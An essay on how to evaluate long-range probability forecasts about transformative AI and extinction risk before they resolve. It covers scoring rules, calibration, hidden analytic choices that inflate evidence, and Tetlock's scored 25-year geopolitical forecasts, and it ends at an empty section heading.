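# Judging long-range probability forecasts about transformative AI before their outcomes are known

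## What these forecasts are and why they cannot be checked in time

Since the mid-2010s, researchers, grant-makers and organised groups of forecasters have published probabilities for how artificial intelligence will affect the world over the coming decades. Most of these forecasts concern distant years such as 2060, 2070 or 2100, but people already use them to choose research topics, set budgets and argue over policy, before anyone can measure their accuracy.

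The forecasts differ in what they predict. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. This forecast is about whether it arrives by 2036, whatever the consequences. He added that without this view, his organisation would probably still have made AI risk a focus area, but with a lower priority.

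Other forecasts give the probability of one outcome by a given year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who were worst at predicting them put it at 7%. Because these figures cover every cause of extinction, they don't give AI's share of the risk or the date when AI might begin to matter.

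A third kind of forecast, a probability allocation, spreads percentages over a list of possible futures and is usually argued for in prose. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave 22% to an AI takeover, a further 9% to the death of most humans by other means, and 15% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some other way, which leaves 54% for everything else. The forecast covers the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so it has no calendar date.

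### The terms

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's original definition also allowed comparison with the agricultural revolution. Because it left so much to judgment, he added a longer definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or it could be central to a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition. He called even this version "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

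*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares earlier definitions, concludes that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. World output grew far more between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, so someone who takes the phrase to be about growth could argue that computers already meet the definition. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encounter Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstand it. Individual forecasters have mostly written their own definitions, so two probabilities for "transformative AI by 2060" may refer to different events.

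The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the date by which its outcome is known. For Karnofsky's 2016 estimate it is 20 years, of which about half have passed. Resolution is the settling of a forecasting question by a known outcome, and it depends on the question's wording as much as on the passage of time. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) checked how old technological and social forecasts had turned out. He could easily judge a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. He could not settle a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, because it comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

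A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, of the events they give a 20% chance, about 20% happen. Calibration alone is only a modest strength because, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look very well calibrated by repeatedly giving 50% to heads on a fair coin.

### Two ways to score a forecast

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the two that matter most here. In both, f is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

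The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), though many authors drop the factor of 2, which halves every figure. If a forecaster gives an event 20% and it happens, f is 0.2 and the score is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. If it does not happen, f is 0.8 and the score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 20% and says so expects a score of 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32. If she says 10% or 30% instead, she expects 0.34.

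The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of f, the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It runs from minus infinity (worst) to 0 (best). A 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it does not.

The Brier and logarithmic rules treat small probabilities differently, and most forecasts of catastrophe are small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.4% and 7% to a lesser disaster, one that would leave people alive to score the forecasts. If it happens, their Brier scores are 1.98 and 1.73, both very poor and fairly close, while their logarithmic scores are −5.5 and −2.7. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 2 and can recover over later questions, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, from which she can never recover. For this reason, Karger and his co-authors prefer the logarithmic rule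 for existential risk.

Karger and colleagues also report a dispute about whether to use a proper scoring rule. Some scholars hold that underestimating an existential risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating one, and that the score should penalize it more. Karger and colleagues answer that a rule that penalizes the two errors unequally would distort the forecasts. They would collect honest probabilities and let policymakers weigh the errors when deciding what to do. This seems right, if only because a reader who knows that a rule rewards exaggeration has to guess how much to subtract.

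### Why one forecast cannot show calibration

A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If she gives an event a 20% chance, she may be well calibrated whether or not it happens, since events given 20% should happen one time in five. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and measuring it takes a large set. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts at 20%, an average of 20 will come true, with a standard deviation of 4, so any count from 12 to 28 is unremarkable. A forecaster whose 20% events really happen 15% or 25% of the time would usually land in that range too.

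A single outcome does carry a little information. For example, Karnofsky's "10% or more" can be read as exactly 10% and compared with a rival's forecast of 50%. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the rival will have given that outcome five times the probability Karnofsky did. If it does not, Karnofsky will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability the rival did. Neither of these ratios, called Bayes factors, is large enough to settle an argument between people who began far apart. But Karnofsky's actual wording is also compatible with 60%, so neither scoring rule can grade his forecast until someone picks a number.

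Rare events make forecasts even harder to check, because the less accurate forecaster can have the better record for a long time. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a large catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance in each year, the average wait is 50 years, and until the catastrophe happens, people who said roughly 0% have a better record than those who correctly said 2%. Twenty years without it are very weak evidence against the 2% forecast, since a 2% annual risk produces such a run about two times in three. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, the total Brier scores over the 50 years are nearly the same, at 1.96 for the 2% forecaster and 2 for the one who said 0%, where lower is better. On the logarithmic rule, where higher is better, the first scores −4.9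 and the second scores negative infinity.

### Three separate obstacles

Forecasts about transformative AI are hard to check because the horizon is long and the event is unique. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that nobody would be left to score them if they came true. Writers often treat these three problems as one, "we can't check it". They are easier to tell apart in cases where each occurs alone.

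A forecast of Brazil's population in 2060 is hard to check only because its horizon is long. Demographers make such forecasts for many countries and years, and each eventually resolves, so a track record accumulates. But forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, and a person can do that very few times in a career if each round takes 30 years. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting contest behind much of what is known about superforecasters, had horizons of one to six months. Habits that work at that range may fail at longer ones. The Samotsvety essay suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next quarter and possibly a bad one for the next half-century. The data needed to check a forecast may also be missing or inconsistent when it comes due. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would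 be 14 or older in 2000, for which a later study found one source that counted people from 15 upwards and another whose figures differed substantially from the first.

A referendum next month will have a clear result soon, but it happens only once, so nobody can test a 20% forecast of it by repeating the vote and counting. Instead, people pool a forecaster's answers to many unlike questions, and if her 20% forecasts come true a fifth of the time, they trust her 20% on the referendum. This assumes that her skill carries over from the pool to the new question. That assumption is reasonable for one vote among other votes, but much less secure for transformative AI, which would by definition rank with the Industrial Revolution. The method is weaker still because forecasts about AI are not independent, and a single surprise about the pace of progress would make a whole batch of them wrong together.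 Uniqueness also removes the usual starting point for an estimate, the base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. An article in Lawfare observes that a base rate can be impossible to construct for rare or unprecedented events.

The third obstacle is that nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction. The question of whether an asteroid will wipe out humanity next year isolates this problem, because the horizon is only twelve months and geologists can estimate how often large bodies strike the Earth. Nobody could collect a reward for predicting extinction either, so forecasters have no incentive to give a high number. People can score these forecasts only if humanity survives, and then the lower forecast always scores better. The superforecasters at 0.4% will therefore outscore those at 7% in every comparison, whichever group was nearer the truth.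 Rewards also provide little incentive when the outcome is extremely good, since a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to a winner who already has it.

Forecasts of transformative AI by 2060 face the first two obstacles, and forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 face all three. Publishing either kind of forecast can also change the outcome. For example, a high published risk may prompt governments to act and prevent the disaster. One can instead ask forecasters for the risk if nobody acts, but their answers can never be checked once somebody has acted.

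Specialists in the field regard this as its central difficulty. For the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) had experts rate the importance of several dozen research questions. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest, at 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it, so the decimals mean little. The agenda leaves open whether near-term progress can be used to validate a long-range forecast that has not yet resolved.

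Some readers conclude that these forecasts are worthless, and one serious argument for that view comes from probability theory. Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule is a good model of ideal reasoning only if the true hypothesis is among those being considered. The Samotsvety essay suggests that for AI it often is not, citing the general failure to foresee large language models. Its author still makes forecasts, because alternatives such as planning around a few imagined scenarios may assume even more about how events will unfold. Percentages also have the advantage that someone could one day find them wrong. Past forecasters who avoided them used words like "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently, and Muehlhauser found that this made their accuracy impossible to assess even after the outcomes were known.

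### Where the numbers come from

How much to trust a probability forecast before its outcome is known depends heavily on how the forecaster arrived at it. Forecasters use six main methods.

- A base rate is the frequency of success in a set of past cases, the reference class, which the forecaster carries over to the new case, as Tom Davidson did in 2021 for the arrival of transformative AI.
- A model ties the outcome to quantities that people can measure, such as the computing power available for training AI systems, and projects those forward, as in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors".
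- A decomposition breaks the outcome into steps, gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones and multiplies them, which is how Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070.
- A survey puts the same question to many specialists, whose answers Karnofsky suspected of being largely off the cuff.
- A tournament has forecasters compete on a common list of questions under rules that reward accuracy, and sometimes persuasion as well.
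- A scenario narrates one course of events in detail, sometimes with dates, as *AI 2027* does, and its probability has to come from one of the other methods or from its writers' judgment.

Real forecasts mix these methods. The most famous successful forecast in AI came from a model. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. But chess had a rating scale that applied to both people and machines, with 30 years of scores. No such scale exists for transformative AI, so every model of its arrival includes a judgment about which measurable quantity to use instead.

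### What a reader can ask on the day

Before the outcome is known, a reader can still ask two questions about a forecast. One is whether its makers carried out an unreported search, meaning that they chose a hypothesis, model, data window or definition from several they tried or could have tried, without saying so. This can happen without bad faith. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who contributed to the Samotsvety essay, knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If a writer picks one after seeing roughly what date each implies, readers of the finished forecast can't see that choice. Choosing which forecasters to ask can have the same effect. Samotsvety's own forecasters were relatively confident of transformative change from AI, while those the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for its tournament were more doubtful, though both groups could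 point to good short-range records. Evidence selected this way looks stronger than it is, because the reader doesn't see the alternatives that pointed elsewhere.

When a forecast is published, readers can already check whether its wording alone would let a stranger decide in 2060 if it had come true. They can also check whether its probabilities are consistent. Karger and colleagues warn that people sometimes give a war within three years a lower probability than a war in a single one of those years, an error that readers can spot before the outcome is known. Readers can also see whether the forecaster named a simple baseline to beat and an event in the next few years that would count against the view. Muehlhauser's findings suggest also asking whether anyone plans to check the forecast later. In many of the exercises he studied, he could find no concrete plan to do so, and as far as he could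 tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the most prominent ones had ever gone back to check.

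## How an unreported search among hypotheses inflates the evidence

How much an unreported search inflates the evidence depends largely on how many analyses the forecaster tried, and in simple cases anyone can calculate the amount.

### The chance of a lucky result

In many sciences, researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. Someone who tests a false idea therefore has a 5% chance of a spurious success. If she runs k independent tests of false ideas, the chance that all of them come out negative is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one spurious success is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20. If she publishes only the success, her readers will think that luck had only a 5% chance of producing it.

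Tests on the same data usually overlap, so the formula overstates the chance of a spurious success. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured that chance by simulating experiments with no real effect. Testing two related outcomes and their average produced a spurious success 9.5% of the time, compared with the 14% the formula gives for three independent tests. Adding ten more subjects per group when the first test failed gave 7.7%, choosing whether and how to adjust for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing which of three experimental conditions to report gave 12.6%. A simulated researcher who did all four had a spurious success 60.7% of the time.

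They also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental piece. According to their dates of birth, the students who heard The Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a result significant at the 5% level, even though a song can't change a person's age. The data were real, but the result came from choices of the same kind, which the experimenters deliberately left out when they first presented it.

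### The same error with Bayes factors

Few AI forecasts involve a significance test, but the error can occur without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will transform the economy once some measurable quantity passes a threshold, and she has ten candidates for that quantity, so her view has ten variants. She uses the record of AI progress so far to compare each variant with a rival view that none of these quantities matters. One variant has a Bayes factor of 20 over the rival. The other nine each have a Bayes factor of 0.5, so the record counts mildly against them.

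Updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Suppose a forecaster checks ten variants of her view against the record, and one has a Bayes factor of 20 over a rival view while the other nine each have 0.5. If she starts at even odds and reports only the best variant, she gets odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. But her view did not pick out that variant in advance. If she considered the ten equally likely before looking, the probability of the record under her view is the average of its probabilities under the ten variants. The Bayes factor for her view is therefore (20 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 2.45, which raises her probability from 50% to 71%.

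The forecaster began with 50% on the rival and 5% on each of the ten variants. After the update, the best variant has 58%, the other nine share 13%, and the rival has 29%. To get 95% for the best variant, she has to start it with the 50% she had spread across all ten, and she can only do that once she knows which one did best.

The correction can be large or small. If she had 39 equally weighted variants, one with a factor of 20 and the rest with 0.5, the average would be exactly 1 and the record would give her view no support. But if nine of the ten variants had a factor of 20 and one had 0.5, the average would be 18, and she would still be at 95%. Reporting the alternatives therefore changes very little when a forecaster's result doesn't depend on which variant she chose.

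Averaging also removes the effect of luck. If the rival view is true, the Bayes factor of a variant chosen beforehand has an expected value of 1, so it reaches 20 at most one time in 20. The best of ten such variants can reach 20 up to half the time. The average of the ten, with weights chosen beforehand, also has an expected value of 1, so it reaches 20 at most one time in 20, regardless of the number of variants.

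### Why nobody needs to be dishonest

Simmons and colleagues say researchers search this way because it is unclear how best to analyze the data and because they want a positive result. In about 30 psychology articles, they found different rules for excluding reaction times that were "too fast" to be genuine. Some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5%, and others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely defend whichever one helps her.

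Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that evidence can be inflated even when a researcher runs a single analysis, if she would have run a different one had the data come out differently. They compare two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One team counted days 6–14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days, while the other counted days 7–14 and compared them only with days 17–25. Each choice had precedent, so either team could have switched to the other's rule after seeing its data and still believed it was following the literature.

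A forecast can easily involve an unreported search. Suppose a forecaster looks at a chart of AI progress, notices that it steepens in 2018, and starts her trend line there because an important technique was spreading at the time. If the chart had steepened in 2015, she would probably have found a good reason to start there instead. She fits only one line and truthfully reports this. The standard protection is preregistration, in which researchers file their choices before they see the data. But the history of computing was public long before anyone used it to forecast transformative AI, so forecasters could see the data before making their choices.

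Some researchers reply that their analysis would have been different with different data because a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken sympathize, but point out that anyone who says this has to give up the 5% threshold, which assumes a fixed analysis, and judge the observation directly. That judgment depends on the prior. They give the example of a well-known study of extrasensory perception, in which participants guessed the future position of an image correctly 53.1% of the time. An analyst who starts by treating every true success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely will find a more than 99% probability that the rate is above one half. An analyst who takes into account the long failure to demonstrate any such ability will not reach that conclusion.

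### The objection that only the evidence matters

Many Bayesians think that worrying about the search is confused. On their view, the probability of a hypothesis depends on its prior and on how well it predicted the data, not on how many other hypotheses somebody tried. If ten forecasters test one variant each, they get the same ten Bayes factors as one forecaster who tests all ten. It would be odd if the best variant were less believable in the second case.

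The objection is partly right. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*, confirm that the Bayes factor between two fixed models doesn't change when a researcher considers more models. But they conclude that the prior probabilities must correct for the search, because the Bayes factor can't. They trace this idea to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in 1939.

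One simulation tested which of 100 candidate variables affected an outcome, when 10 had real effects and 90 were pure noise. When every combination of variables had the same prior probability, which sounds neutral, the analysis wrongly accepted 10 of the noise variables. A second prior gave equal probability to each possible number of variables and divided it equally among the combinations of that size. With 30 candidates, this prior favours "no variable matters" over "this one variable matters" by 30 to 1, and with 60 candidates by 60 to 1. With this prior, the analysis accepted none of the noise variables, but it also lost some true findings. The probability that one of the weaker real variables mattered fell from 99% to 5%. *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (2026) still makes the correction through the choice of prior.

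The objection holds if the forecaster fixed the weights before seeing the evidence and reports every variant, because the average then already accounts for the search. A further penalty for the number of tries would count the search twice.

It fails if she sets the weights afterwards. With the ten Bayes factors above, giving the best variant half of the weight and splitting the rest equally raises the result from 71% to 91%, while giving it 2% lowers the result to 47%. Readers of the finished forecast can't tell whether she always favored a weight of one half or came to favor it after seeing the Bayes factors. She can also change the result by changing the list of variants. If she adds four near-copies of the best one, each with a factor of 20, and weights all fourteen equally, the result is 88%.

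If a forecaster tries several variants and readers see only the best, they have different evidence from hers. They know that she found a variant that did well, and they have to ask how likely she was to find one even if her view were wrong. Suppose each variant has a 5% chance of doing well by luck. If she tried one, its success is at most 20 times as probable under her view as under the rival view. If she tried ten independent variants, luck would produce at least one success 40% of the time, so at least one success is at most 2.5 times as probable under her view. If she tried twenty, the limit is about 1.6. Bayes' rule requires this adjustment because the way the result reached readers is part of their evidence.

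The statistician Andrew Gelman co-wrote a 2012 article called "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons." He wrote in 2014 that he now spent much of his time worrying about them (*In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*).

### Prediction versus accommodation

Philosophers have a much older version of this dispute, about whether data support a hypothesis less when it accommodates them than when it predicts them. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without that help. Forecasts for 2060 or 2100 have few successful predictions when they are published, so most of their support comes from fitting past data. If accommodated data count for less, these forecasts have less support than they seem to.

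The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory which predicts something surprising must be true and John Stuart Mill thought such predictions would impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later suggested why prediction seems to count for more than it does. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and he thought that this reason and the data together support the hypothesis, regardless of which came first, the hypothesis or the data.

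Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them, although some philosophers have claimed that they give it no support at all. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, and then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion she drew. She built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well. But she already knew how drawing from an urn works and had only one number left to estimate.

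John Worrall explains what happens when that background knowledge is missing. On his account, data used to set an adjustable number in a theory support the finished version only if the theory's core has independent support. In forecasting, this means past data can fix the doubling time of an exponential trend very precisely and still give little reason to think the trend will continue for 40 years. I think this is the most useful idea in the debate for readers of long-range forecasts, because the core of these forecasts typically rests on judgment even when their numbers come from data.

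Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, which means matching the accidents in the data along with the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before building hers. If we can examine both theories, we can score them directly, for example by the logarithm of the probability that a theory's best-fitting version gives the data, minus its number of adjustable parameters. If the logarithm is −50 for a straight line with two parameters and −48 for a curve with five, the scores are −52 and −53, so the line should predict better even though the curve fits more closely. Once we have these scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If we can't see how the theories were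 made, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

As in the answer to the Bayesian objection, the forecaster's history matters to readers who can't inspect her work. The scoring rule penalizes the parameters within a model but not the number of models she compared. Someone who tries hundreds of simple curves can overfit as badly as someone who uses one complicated curve.

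Most philosophers now accept some version of this modest position, called weak predictivism, on which prediction is a sign of some other virtue in a hypothesis. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, accepts it too but argues that accommodation also has an advantage. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to fabricate or shade the data so that it comes true, while one who hasn't yet formed a hypothesis does not. We should therefore trust accommodated data slightly more. Suppose we should give a hypothesis a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they aren't. If we are 95% sure the data are accurate, we should give it 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5%, and if we are only 85% sure, 72.5%.

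For long-range AI forecasts this advantage is probably small, because forecasters mostly use economic and computing data that other people collected for other purposes. It matters more when a forecaster later grades her own short-range predictions, because she has a reason to interpret unclear outcomes in her favour.

### Where the choices hide in a forecast about AI

In a long-range forecast, at least six choices can conceal a search.

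- **The reference class.** If a forecaster takes her base rate from a class of events that happened twice in 100 years, she gets about 2% a year, or 51% over 35 years. A class with one event in 200 years gives 16%.
- **The definition of the event.** AI that could do half of all paid work will arrive no later than AI that could do all of it, so a forecaster can move her date by changing the definition and leaving everything else alone.
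- **The data window.** Suppose a quantity has doubled every year over the past decade but every six months recently, and has to grow a thousandfold. The long window gives ten years and the short one gives five. The end of the window is a choice as well. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with ten subjects per group and tested again after every new one had a spurious success 22% of the time, and a forecaster who watches a trend until it looks steep enough to publish is doing something similar.
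- **The functional form**, meaning the type of curve. If a quantity was 1 ten years ago and is 2 today, a straight line gives 3 in ten years' time and an exponential gives 4. A hyperbola, whose growth rate rises as the quantity grows, gives infinity. All three pass exactly through both points.
- **The list of outcomes.** A forecaster with no strong opinion who spreads her percentages evenly over "disaster" and "no disaster" gives disaster 50%. If she splits disaster into four kinds and again spreads them evenly, she gives it 80%.
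- **The choice of experts**, and of how to combine their answers. If five experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, their median is 1% and their mean is 11%.

With only two defensible options for each of these choices, there are 64 possible forecasts, and readers normally see one. Publishing all of them, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis, would show how much the forecast depends on the choices. The 64 forecasts are far from independent, so the formula for k tries doesn't apply to them directly, but their spread is a reasonable guide to how much the forecaster could have changed the result by choosing differently.

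Psychologists usually search for an analysis that shows an effect, because journals prefer to publish effects. In AI forecasting, the search can favour different answers. Someone who expects transformative AI soon may stop adjusting her model when it gives 2035, and someone who thinks the field is prone to hype may stop at 2090. A forecaster who worries about sounding alarmist can adjust her model until it gives a low probability of catastrophe, and another can just as easily reach a high one. Several forecasters may also adjust towards the same respected estimate, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation.

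A forecaster can also mislead herself in this way. Suppose she already gives transformative AI by 2060 odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and she adjusts a model until it gives about the same figure. If she then treats the model as separate evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, her odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%, although the model's figure only reflects what she already believed.

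## Twenty-five-year forecasts that have come due

Old forecasts are valuable evidence because forecasters recorded them before they could know the outcomes, but few include probabilities. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies that scored large, varied sets of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and found none without serious methodological flaws. He knew, however, that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected 25-year forecasts, most of which would come due by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored some of them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

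### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock's original project mostly asked about events one to five years away. Few people expected to find skill at 25 years, so he asked long-range questions only occasionally, and the small groups who answered them did so in a hurry. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The declaration had to be backed by at least one verifiable test. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

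The specialists classified themselves. In 1988, four people agreed that they had spent a good part of their career studying nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, people were instructed to claim expertise only if they had written on the topic, and eleven claimed it for proliferation and nine for borders. The generalists were highly educated people without that background. Everyone chose from eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, and anyone who thought a risk was closer to 0 than to 10% had to answer 0. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0.

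Three countries on the nuclear lists changed status. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those about secession in Sudan and the border between Russia and Ukraine.

The table gives average Brier scores without the factor of 2, so they run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It includes two mechanical forecasts for comparison. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case a probability equal to the observed frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

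| Question and range | Cases that changed | "No change" | Base rate known in hindsight | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
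| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists were also less alarmist. Across all three forecast ranges, events that specialists rated above 50% happened 51 times out of 66, compared with 46 out of 83 for generalists. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders.

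The nuclear result rests on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues report that chance would produce a gap this large between specialists and generalists less than one time in a thousand, but their significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year and range as separate observations. Only ten of the 126 had positive outcomes, and five of those came from Pakistan's nuclear tests. The specialists still led after several changes to the scoring, including one that assumed Iran had got the bomb.

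Error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Some of that growth comes from the longer window, in which more things change. Comparing forecasters with the hindsight base rate adjusts for this. On borders, both groups cut the base rate's error by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists cut it by two thirds at 10 years and by half at 25. These fractions are rough because they come from rounded scores.

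Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years. On the extended curve, forecasters on borders fall to the level of a constant 50% forecast just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists stay ahead of it for the whole century. Beating a constant 50% forecast doesn't prove much, because that forecast scores 0.25 and the "no change" forecast does better in every row of the table.

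### Why this was a favourable test

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give long-range forecasters a chance. They wanted outcomes that change in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, because rarer changes would make the questions too easy and more common ones might make them hopeless. The present is a good guide to the future for such variables, and the warning signs of nuclear proliferation were public. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and North Korea and Pakistan had weapons programmes under way. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away.

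They concede that sceptics can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period. The choice of exercises matters too. Their rule admitted only exercises with at least 25 forecasters, and the 1988 round, with 13, meets it only if pooled with 1997. Muehlhauser lists another exercise from the same project with 25-year questions, on famine, massacres and epidemics. The 2024 paper does not score it or list the exercises its rule excluded. There may be an innocent explanation, such as too few participants, but readers can't tell whether the omitted forecasts did worse.

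Forecasts of transformative AI lack most of these advantages. The nuclear specialists outperformed the generalists almost entirely because they were much better at telling the countries that would declare from those that wouldn't. The two groups' calibration was nearly the same. A probability for transformative AI by 2060 concerns a single outcome, so the forecaster has no set of cases to tell apart. Some inputs to such a forecast, such as population or electricity supply, do behave like Tetlock's variables, but a good record on those would support only the inputs.

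The question in the data closest to a forecast of AI catastrophe is about nuclear war. In 1997 the forecasters gave the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation specialists gave averages of 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%, and the others gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores. If somebody had used one before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier scores, 0.85 against 0.73. Their better record also doesn't help estimate the risk up to 2097, because the two groups gave nearly the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years.

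The study suggests a check that readers can make when a forecast appears. If a risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than this calculation implies. Tetlock and colleagues say that the more accurate forecasters came closer to it, so the check might help readers judge accuracy. The support for that is thin, since their regression found no significant difference between specialists and generalists (p = 0.31). The check also assumes a constant risk, and few people expect the risk from AI to be the same in every decade.

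### Why most older exercises teach little

Tetlock asked precise questions and collected numerical answers, but most earlier forecasting exercises did neither. Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why those exercises are uninformative. Four have come up already: vague wording, missing data, unquantified confidence and weak incentives. Most exercises also lack a baseline, such as a trend line drawn at the time, so a reader can't tell whether 60% correct is impressive. Few were designed to show which methods made forecasters more accurate. It is also hard to know whether lessons from forecasts on topics such as fuel efficiency apply to the questions a grant-maker faces.

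Muehlhauser tried to avoid these problems by commissioning a new study of several hundred old forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. The study went wrong because its graders read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described which antennas three deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no date of first occurrence, yet many forecasts of this kind received a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

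### How the grader moves the result

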